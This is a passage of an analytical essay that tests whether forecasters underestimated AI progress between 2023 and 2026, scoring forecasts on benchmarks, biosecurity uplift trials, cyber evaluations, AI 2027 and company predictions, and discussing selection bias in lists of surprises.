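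An example similar to one by titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who explained the error, shows how. Suppose a member thinks that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and that 20% would choose it if it weren't. If that member gives rapid progress a 23% chance, the expected vote share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. The survey penalised squared error, so 36% was the best answer to give. On the same assumptions, a member who answered 23% would give rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

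Few people would do this calculation partway through a survey, and the question was three and a half pages long. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Nobody can now tell how many members gave a vote share rather than their own probability.

The institute corrected the paper, which now presents the 23% as a share of the panel. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but the institute can score a question about the vote. He also argued that the error did not greatly affect the paper's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, but would have asked for the experts' own probabilities as well.

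Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also pointed out that even the slow scenario had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some modern homes by the end of 2030, while the Metaculus median for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. Panel members who expected less progress than the slow scenario described had no lower option to choose, so the answers may make the panel look more optimistic than it was. Neither problem affects LEAP's benchmark questions, which resolve on published scores.

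### Hard programming problems

LEAP's fourth survey, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, asked forecasters to predict the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro. The benchmark uses problems from programming contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, and its creators keep adding new ones so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the 2025 paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that the best model, working without outside tools, solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones.

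In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% at about the time the survey closed, about five years ahead of that forecast. But a quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030.

The score comes from a hard set of only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that when the survey asked the question, the four leading models had each solved one problem, but not all the same one, so together they had solved three. By that count GPT-5.2 added only two, and the reader concluded that AI as a whole had improved less than a jump from one to five suggests.

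The median forecast for 2026 was a score of 14%, or about two problems out of 15. AI systems had already solved three between them, so a single model with their combined strengths would have beaten the forecast.

Luck may also have helped, since the question counts only the best score reached and a later, weaker result can't lower it. A model that solves five of 15 problems could have an underlying success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%, though even the bottom of that range is slightly above 14%.

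### A virology test

Before LEAP's first results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. They estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how that chance would change if AI gained certain abilities.

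Most participants did not expect AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. The test asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year and raised it to 1.5% if AI reached that level.

By April 2025, a few months after the survey, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it matched the top-performing virologists. The typical forecast was therefore at least about five years too late. The institute thinks AI had probably also met a second condition, a strong score on long-form questions about biological threats.

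The error came to light so quickly that the experts probably misjudged existing models more than the pace of progress. Many seem not to have known how well AI could already answer such questions. The outdated Cybench score in the AI Digest survey may have caused a similar but smaller error.

### Beginners in the laboratory

The virology test shows whether a model can answer experts' questions, but a beginner using the same model may still fail in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial to test whether models help beginners with laboratory work. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience and worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that model the work of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the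 leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without their safety filters.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) succeeded at all three core tasks, the trial's main outcome. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Other results suggest such a benefit. The AI group completed more of the individual steps at 21 of the 22 points the researchers tracked, and finished the cell-culture task about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trial is therefore good evidence that AI did not have a large effect in mid-2025, but only weak evidence that it had a small one.

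Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone work teaches manual skills better than text does.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports a more worrying result from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with the internet alone. The two findings are compatible because writing a plan is closer to what the virology test measures, while the trial's participants had to carry out the work.

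### Forecasts of the trial

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's main outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the median forecasts with the actual result in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The first row shows what the trial's designers assumed when they chose the sample size.

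| Source | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial designers | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Every group overpredicted, and the virologists were furthest off. Superforecasters came closest, although they had done worse than the domain experts on the XPT's AI benchmarks. The ranking is uncertain because the groups were small and none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

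Judging by the last column, the virologists seem to have misjudged beginners' ability much more than the effect of AI. They greatly overestimated how many people could do the work at all, but they expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, close to the 1.3-fold benefit that Hong and colleagues estimated from pooled data on the three core tasks. The interval around that estimate is 0.69 to 2.35, so it is also consistent with the doubling that superforecasters expected.

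These forecasters also put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. That matches the 2025 study's baseline, even though o3 had by then met the condition that was supposed to raise the figure to 1.5%. The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, but it suggests that the actual test result worried people less than the earlier experts had predicted.

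### Hacking

Cybench scores had already beaten the AI Digest forecast, and results on AISI's private tests were similarly surprising. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies METR's time-horizon method to hacking. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% time horizon was 16 minutes. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

AISI sharply revised its estimate of the growth rate within three months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports separate estimates by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that tested ten security professionals.

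| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026, for the period since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both of AISI's trend lines. AISI had warned that its fitted curve was not a prediction, so this doesn't count as a failed forecast. But anyone who extended either line to plan ahead would have underestimated both models.

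It is hard to say how far above the lines the two models were, because AISI's longest task takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a cap on the number of tokens it could use. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and solved the sixth after AISI removed the cap. Before these models appeared, dropping any single model from the data left the estimated doubling time between 4.1 and 5 months, so the February estimate did not depend heavily on any one model's result.

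AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. AISI then spent five months on a harder test, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, and the pace caught AISI off guard, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

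Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática* reports that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Sky News that no model had been expected to pass the cybersecurity test until 2027. This is weak evidence of a bad forecast, because Narayan disclosed the expectation only after the models had passed and gave no probability. AISI published the result on 1 December 2026, so the expectation may have been wrong by as little as a month.

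The simulated network had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

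## What did forecasters overestimate in the same years?

Forecasters also expected too much of AI in cases other than the laboratory trial. The most detailed record of such errors concerns AI 2027, because Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors later graded it themselves. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, published it in April 2025. AI 2027 described AI companies fully automating coding at about the start of 2027 and building superintelligence by the end of that year, and it included many dated figures that anyone could check.

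### The pace of progress

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures the pace of progress relative to the AI 2027 scenario, where 1 means that events are keeping up and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after the scenario's publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so on these dates alone it moved at about a third of the scenario's pace. The project's own calculation for valuation gave 44%.

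Across all categories, the project estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become 32, so full automation of coding would come in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. The project expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in later years, which moves the two dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

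The 65% figure is an average by category. A plain average of all 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. The project preferred to average by category because it was less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about what they could do with it. This is reasonable for predicting when advanced AI will arrive, but it makes the scenario's record look worse than a plain average does.

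| Category | AI 2027 | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's run rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 44% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Behind |
| 80% time horizon | Two different curves | | 104% or 66% |
| AI's speed-up of AI research | Higher than the project now thinks it was | About the level assumed for early 2025 | 17% |

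The time horizon forecast has two grades because the project's original graph contained an error. METR's 80% horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve among those from the same model in which AI matches the best human coders in March 2027. Readers in April 2025 saw only the faulty curve, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the published forecast, though 1.04 is better evidence about the model's assumptions.

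The 17% concerns how much faster AI companies do software research with AI's help than without it, which nobody can observe directly. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo explained that the estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as the one he and his colleagues had originally made for early 2025. Measured against that original estimate, the speed-up had hardly grown. But they had since lowered their early-2025 estimate, and from that lower base the speed-up had grown about as fast as they expected. In another comment, the AI Futures Project attributed the high original estimate to AI 2027 coming out before METR published its trial of AI coding tools.

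The scenario did not overestimate revenue. It has the leading company's run rate reaching $55 billion by the end of 2026, a level Anthropic had passed by October. Lifland wrote in the Second Thoughts comments that valuations were also close to the scenario's $1 trillion for April 2026, though he was relying on secondary markets, where investors resell shares in private companies. OpenAI's official valuation at the time was $852 billion.

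AI 2027 was also never the group's central forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one co-author calls it roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. If so, the group saw about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly. A pace of 65% shows that the scenario was too fast, but it is little evidence that the group was biased. Lifland's own median for superhuman coding was 2030, later than the December 2028 his model gave at the time.

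### From 65% to 75%, and perhaps ahead

An earlier outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more favorable. It found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, about a month late. That cannot be true of the SWE-bench Verified forecast, which the best models still had not met at the end of the year.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put the pace at 70% to 90%, with a single estimate of about 75%. The figure rose partly because the project no longer graded the old predictions, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, which contained the scenario's clearest numerical miss. The worst remaining error was overestimating how prominent AI would become in public opinion, since the survey the project used showed no change. Respondents to the AI Digest survey had also overestimated public concern.

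Some of the scenario's events for mid-2026 also failed to happen. In the scenario, the Chinese government merged the country's AI projects and gave priority to acquiring chips, but by August the writers had seen no sign of this. The leading American company also secured itself against major criminal hackers and disloyal employees in the scenario. The writers doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had done so, partly because neither was secure against current AI agents.

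The category with the lowest grade then changed direction. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate, since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. In AI 2027, AI reaches that pace five months later.

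The research speed-up, which looked like the scenario's largest overestimate in early 2026, may turn out to be an underestimate. The evidence is less solid than a benchmark score, because METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration factor from 1.3 to 3, and it measured progress on well-specified tasks at one company. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much". He also acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder to check.

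### SWE-bench Verified

Two forecasts overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects in which a model must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. AI 2027 forecast a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best was 74.5%. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey expected 88% by the end of the year, when the best was 80.9%. Some respondents argued for high scores because the tasks suited reasoning models and companies trained specifically to do well on them. Epoch AI thought these arguments were broadly right and was puzzled that scores had not come closer to 90%.

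One possible explanation is that some of the tests were wrong. Epoch AI doubted this, because earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10% and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. But a month later, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

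That makes at least 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. A model that failed all of them could score no more than 84%, which is below the survey's 88%. But models had together solved 435 of the 500 problems, leaving 65 unsolved, so they must have solved at least 17 of the faulty ones. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a score above 90% for Claude Mythos Preview, so that model alone must have solved at least 32 of them.

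A model may pass a faulty test by guessing what the test's writer wanted or by remembering the original fix. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so they may have remembered some fixes, and the later scores may overstate how well they write code.

Faulty tests therefore probably held scores down at the end of 2025 but didn't make 88% impossible. The forecast came true about four months late, a modest error for one made a year ahead. Faulty tests explain less of the miss in AI 2027. The best score on the same tests rose by more than six points between mid-2025 and the end of the year, so at least that much of the 10.5-point gap was a real delay.

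### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of about 2,500 very hard questions that specialists in many academic subjects wrote for the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. When the two organisations released it in January 2025, the best models answered fewer than 10% correctly, but its creators wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of the year. In November, Google reported 37.5% without tools for Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic reported more than 50% without tools for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, about four months after the forecast date.

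Models with web search and the ability to run code reached 50% sooner. In July 2025, xAI claimed just over 50% for Grok 4 Heavy with tools, though only on the questions without images. The forecast can therefore count as a small miss or a hit, depending on whether tool use and text-only scores are allowed. It also had no probability attached, and "plausible" is a much weaker commitment than a median forecast or a bet. One bet that year, on whether AI would pass 85% on FrontierMath, also resolved to no.

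### Developers who expected to work faster

Forecasters overestimated how much AI coding tools would speed up experienced developers in a 2025 trial by METR. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. The economists METR surveyed expected a 39% cut, and the machine-learning experts expected 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

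In a small trial of developers who already knew a large body of code, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI was forecast to take 76 minutes with it, but took 119. Even afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. People who know their code well have the least to gain from an assistant that does not, so the trial is weak evidence about beginners or new projects. But the forecasts were about these same developers and tasks, so the narrow setting does not explain the error.

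METR's later follow-up found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, according to the AI Futures Project's August update. The update adds that METR thought this too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The developers' original forecast of 24% less time amounts to a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Even with newer tools, the measured benefit was below what developers had expected from the tools of early 2025, though this selection bias could account for the difference.

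The trial also weakens other evidence about AI's effect on research, because much of it is self-reported. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the reported speed-up in coding rose from 1.25 times in September 2025 to 4 times in April 2026. METR's November report found that employees with access to the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive. If people can believe they are 20% faster when they are 19% slower, such figures may be far too high. The AI Futures Project accepts that staff probably overestimate the effect but argues that the growth rate is still informative unless the bias is growing too. But the two surveys used different samples, which weakens this argument, and the September one covered only 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent.

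Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code between June and September of that year, and that it might be writing essentially all of it by about March 2026. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged that the 90% forecast had not come true, though it called the situation somewhat complicated. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the company's merged code at more than 80% in May 2026, so even at Anthropic the 90% milestone seems to have been at least eight months late.

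Redwood also doubts that the share of code matters much. Anthropic's engineers reported working only 20% to 40% faster when AI was probably already writing most of the code they committed. Amodei's forecast was too early even on this measure, which makes AI look more useful than it was.

### Robots and dates for general intelligence

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and xAI, made several predictions that did not come true on time. In July 2025, he said that Tesla's robotaxis would probably be available to half of the US population by the end of the year, but by then the service covered only Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. In January 2025, he said he expected Tesla to build several thousand Optimus humanoid robots that year and was confident that they would do useful work, but a year later he told investors that Optimus was still in research and development. In April 2024, Reuters reported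 his prediction that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025, or within two years. At the end of 2025, the best agents still failed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person five hours. By 2026, he expected artificial general intelligence by the end of that year, according to *situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic officially forecasts "powerful AI", meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, for late 2026 or early 2027, so it is too early to call that forecast wrong. In late 2025, Redwood put the chance that it would come true at about 6%.

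## Did underprediction end between 2023 and 2026?

The evidence on whether underprediction ended is mixed. People who forecast benchmark scores a year ahead in the winter of 2024–25 came fairly close, but many forecasts made later in 2025 and in 2026 were again too low. Musk and Amodei predicted some advances too early, which shows that some forecasters expected too much of AI, but not that underprediction had ended. Judging that requires comparing how often forecasts were too low and too high in a fair sample.

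The table lists the main cases. A near-tie is a result within 3% of the forecast. The last column shows whether the question came from a set fixed in advance. "Whole" means the table covers all of the set's results so far, "part" means it covers only some, and "single" means the question wasn't part of such a set.

| Question | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
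| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Christiano; Yudkowsky | February 2022 | 8%; 16% | Yes | Under | Single |
| MMLU, June 2023 | Hypermind | July 2022 | 72.5% | 86.4% | Under, 14 points | Part |
| MATH, June 2023 | Metaculus | Before June 2023 | 76.3% | 69.6% | Over, 7 points | Part |
| MATH, MMLU and QuALITY | XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | 7% to 20% chance of the results | Scores higher than expected | Under | Part |
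| Year of Olympiad gold | XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | About 2035 | 2025 | Under, 10 years | Part |
| AI smarter than any human | Musk | April 2024 | End of 2025 | Not by then | Over | Single |
| 85% on ARC-AGI-1 | Metaculus (four people) | Before December 2024 | July 2026 | December 2024 | Under, 19 months | Single |
| Unsolved problem in mathematics | AI researchers | December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026, review pending | Under, 28 years | Part |
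| Matching the best virologists on a test | Biology experts and generalists | Winter 2024–25 | After 2030 | By April 2025 | Under, 5 years or more | Part |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | AI Digest | Winter 2024–25 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Near-tie | Whole |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest | Winter 2024–25 | 88% | 80.9% | Over, 7 points | Whole |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | AI Digest | Winter 2024–25 | 62% | 82% | Under, 20 points | Whole |
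| OSWorld, end of 2025 | AI Digest | Winter 2024–25 | 60% | 72.6% | Under, 13 points | Whole |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest | Winter 2024–25 | 40% | 40.7% | Near-tie | Whole |
| Revenue of three AI companies | AI Digest | Winter 2024–25 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Under, 1.9 times | Whole |
| Higher OpenAI risk ratings (hacking, autonomy, weapons) | AI Digest | Winter 2024–25 | 60%, 65%, 30% | All three rose | Under on weapons | Whole |
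| Americans most worried about technology | AI Digest | Winter 2024–25 | 2% | 0.6% | Over, 3 times | Whole |
| Experienced developers' time with AI | Economists and AI experts | Early 2025 | 38% to 39% less | 19% more | Over | Single |
| AI writing 90% of code | Amodei | 2025 | By September 2025 | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Over, 8 months or more | Single |
| AI 2027's figures for 2025 | AI Futures Project | April 2025 | Pace of 1 | Pace of about 0.65 | Over | Whole |
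| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | LEAP experts | Mid-2025 | 60% to 90% | 94% by September 2026 | Under, 4 years | Part |
| Beginners' success in the laboratory with AI | 77 forecasters | Before the result | 27% | 5.2% | Over, 5 times | Single |
| Millennium problem by 2027 | LEAP experts | Autumn 2025 | 10% | September 2026, review pending | Under | Part |
| 50% on ARC-AGI-2 by end of 2025 | Manifold | October 2025 | 6% | 54% | Under | Single |
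| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | Late 2025 | 14% | 33% by about December 2025 | Under, 19 points | Part |
| 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | Cotra | January 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours, second-hand | Under so far | Part |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Not due | Part |
| DeepSeek-R1, AI prices, ARC-AGI-3, hacking tests | Various | Various | No number with a date and probability | | Cannot be scored | |

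Sixteen rows are underpredictions and eight are overpredictions. A fair coin tossed 24 times gives sixteen or more heads about 8% of the time, so this split would be only moderate evidence of bias even if the rows were independent. They are not, because the Olympiad medal accounts for two of the underpredictions and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof accounts for two more.

### A sign test on the 2025 survey

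The AI Digest survey is the best test of whether underprediction ended, because its organisers picked five benchmarks before anyone knew the results, and all five came due on the same day. In a sign test, an analyst counts how many outcomes beat the median forecast and ignores the size of each miss. If the forecasters had no bias, each outcome would be equally likely to fall above or below the median, which gives 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns. Five of these have exactly four outcomes above the median and one has all five, so the chance of at least four is 6/32, or about 19%.

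Four of the five outcomes beat the median forecast, but two of them barely did. RE-Bench was 0.03 above the forecast, and FrontierMath was 0.7 points above, or about two problems out of 300. Without those two, two of three outcomes beat the median, and chance alone would produce at least that many half the time. Adding the survey's questions on revenue and public concern makes it three of five, and chance would also produce at least that many half the time.

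People who say the bias ended often have this result in mind, but the test is too weak to support the claim. With five questions, it can detect bias at the usual 5% threshold only if all five outcomes beat the forecasters' median. If the forecasters were still biased enough that 70% of outcomes would beat their median in the long run, all five would do so only 17% of the time, so the test would miss the bias 83% of the time. Detecting a bias of that size 80% of the time would take nearly 40 independent questions.

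The evidence for an earlier claim of recovery is weaker. Sarma and colleagues conclude from Steinhardt's contests that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated benchmark progress. But the second-year round had only two questions, too few to support the comparison.

### One new model, many outcomes

Even 40 questions might not be enough if they all concern benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that scores on the survey's five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying ability. If they always moved together, the five outcomes would provide no more evidence than one. Almost any group of forecasters would then look too cautious after a good year for AI and too bold after a poor one.

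*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast when AI would reach particular milestones, but that failed and it became an audit of the public evidence that such forecasts use. It reports three weaknesses in that evidence. Few AI systems have results on all the measures a forecaster wants to connect, such as computing power and ability. Scores from different versions of a benchmark are hard to join into one series. Much of the evidence also comes from a few research programmes.

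All three affect the table. The 2025 FrontierMath forecasts were about a problem set that Epoch later corrected heavily. The Forecasting Research Institute collected the forecasts behind eight of the 28 rows, so a quirk in how it words questions or recruits forecasters could bias several rows at once. Counting rows wrongly treats such cases as independent confirmation of each other.

### Lists of surprises

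The way people collect cases is a bigger problem than the number of them. An AI system reaching a milestone makes news on a particular day, so writers are more likely to notice it than a milestone that fails to arrive, which usually isn't reported. Suppose an unbiased forecaster answers 100 questions, and 50 outcomes beat the forecast while 50 fall short. If writers notice 40 of the outcomes that beat the forecast but only 10 of those that fell short, their list will be 80% underpredictions.

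*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade". Its examples include MATH, MMLU and ARC-AGI. Scores on ARC-AGI rose only from 0% to 5% between 2020 and 2024, which it says led many people to expect years of slow progress, but it cites no numerical forecast for that benchmark. It also describes Steinhardt's 2023 contest as an underestimate, although both Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd had forecast higher MATH scores than models achieved. Each surprise on such a list may be real, but the list can't show how often surprises happen.

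Selecting forecasts differently produces the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By 4 September it had logged eleven and settled five, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The four failed predictions were that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Bold predictions usually attract attention, so a list of the loudest will contain many that were too bold.

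A fair estimate of bias requires a set of questions fixed in advance and then scored in full. The table's last column shows how much this matters.

| Source of the forecast | Underpredictions | Overpredictions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole set | 4 | 3 |
| Part of a set | 9 | 1 |
| Single question | 3 | 4 |

The underpredictions come mostly from partly reported sets of forecasts. In seven of those nine cases, AI beat the forecast before its date arrived. These include the researchers' median date of 2054 and the LEAP forecast of FrontierMath scores in 2030. Forecasts on other questions in the same sets may prove too optimistic, but nobody can know until their dates pass. The AI Digest respondents may have done better because their whole set is visible, or because they followed AI closely and forecast only a year ahead.

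Other fully scored sets also show less bias than the lists of surprises do. The 69 questions from the tournament Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 showed no bias overall, though forecasts of benchmark scores were too low. In 2016, the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing high-school essays. Alexander judged in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) that the experts had got the timing about right. The XPT is another fixed set, but the Forecasting Research Institute has been able to score only 38 of its 172 questions, and only four of those 38 are the famous AI misses.

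Forecasting questions can be unrepresentative even when they are fixed in advance. Organisers prefer outcomes that anyone can check, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this favours clear-cut tasks over messy real work. A set made up mostly of benchmarks can therefore give a fair estimate of bias about benchmarks but little evidence of whether people underestimate AI in general. Scoring also leaves room for choice. The AI Futures Project, for example, calculated different averages for AI 2027.

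### Todd's scoring of 18 months

Todd makes the broadest case that underprediction continued. In March 2025, he had argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. On 24 October 2026, he scored his own and other people's forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress, comparing each with the latest figure. He used AI companies' revenue, AI 2027, a survey of AI researchers and LEAP, which he had joined as a forecaster in August 2025. For his own formal forecasts, he also checked whether the figure fell inside his range.

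He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly the only people who expected too much, and only by a little. He thinks someone who assumed that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

| Measure | Other forecasts | Todd's forecast | Latest figure |
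|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mostly lower than his | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Lower than his on average | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | About 3 hours by end of 2026 | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |
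| AI companies' run rate | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | $225 billion for frontier companies by end of 2026 | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

Todd counts three of his five forecasts as inside his ranges and two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, as far too low. If he meant his ranges to contain the outcome 80% of the time, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time. His record is therefore weak evidence of bias, even though both misses were in the same direction. The 53% he reports also conflicts with the 33% that GPT-5.2 scored on the benchmark's hard problems at about that time. He may have used a different part or version of the test, but both figures are well above his forecast.

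The most striking gap is in mathematics. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences answered the December 2024 survey, and their median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 21 months after the survey. If a typical researcher gave a solution a 50% chance of coming by 2054 and thought it equally likely to come in any year, they gave it only about a 4% chance of coming that soon. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, and the median LEAP expert said 10%.

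Formal recognition of any of these proofs could take years, but the proofs are becoming easier to examine. According to thezvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #196*, Anthropic has used Claude to cut the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Even so, the three low probabilities count as one surprise, shared by three groups of forecasters.

### Which forecasts did Todd choose?

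Todd's forecasts on LEAP are better evidence than a list of surprises, because he committed to them before he knew the outcomes. But his comparisons cover only a few of the panel's questions. LEAP also covers robotics, the economic effects of AI, and security and geopolitics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Four of Todd's five measures are benchmarks or revenue, where AI has moved fast and recent public figures are available. He says most forecasters, himself included, rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, but this isn't one of his numerical comparisons.

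His ranking of the groups doesn't hold on every question either. LEAP's superforecasters expected slightly longer time horizons than the experts by the end of 2026 (3.5 hours against 3.4), and they expected an 80% horizon of eight hours to arrive two years sooner than the experts did. The public expected the slowest progress on both questions, as Todd found overall.

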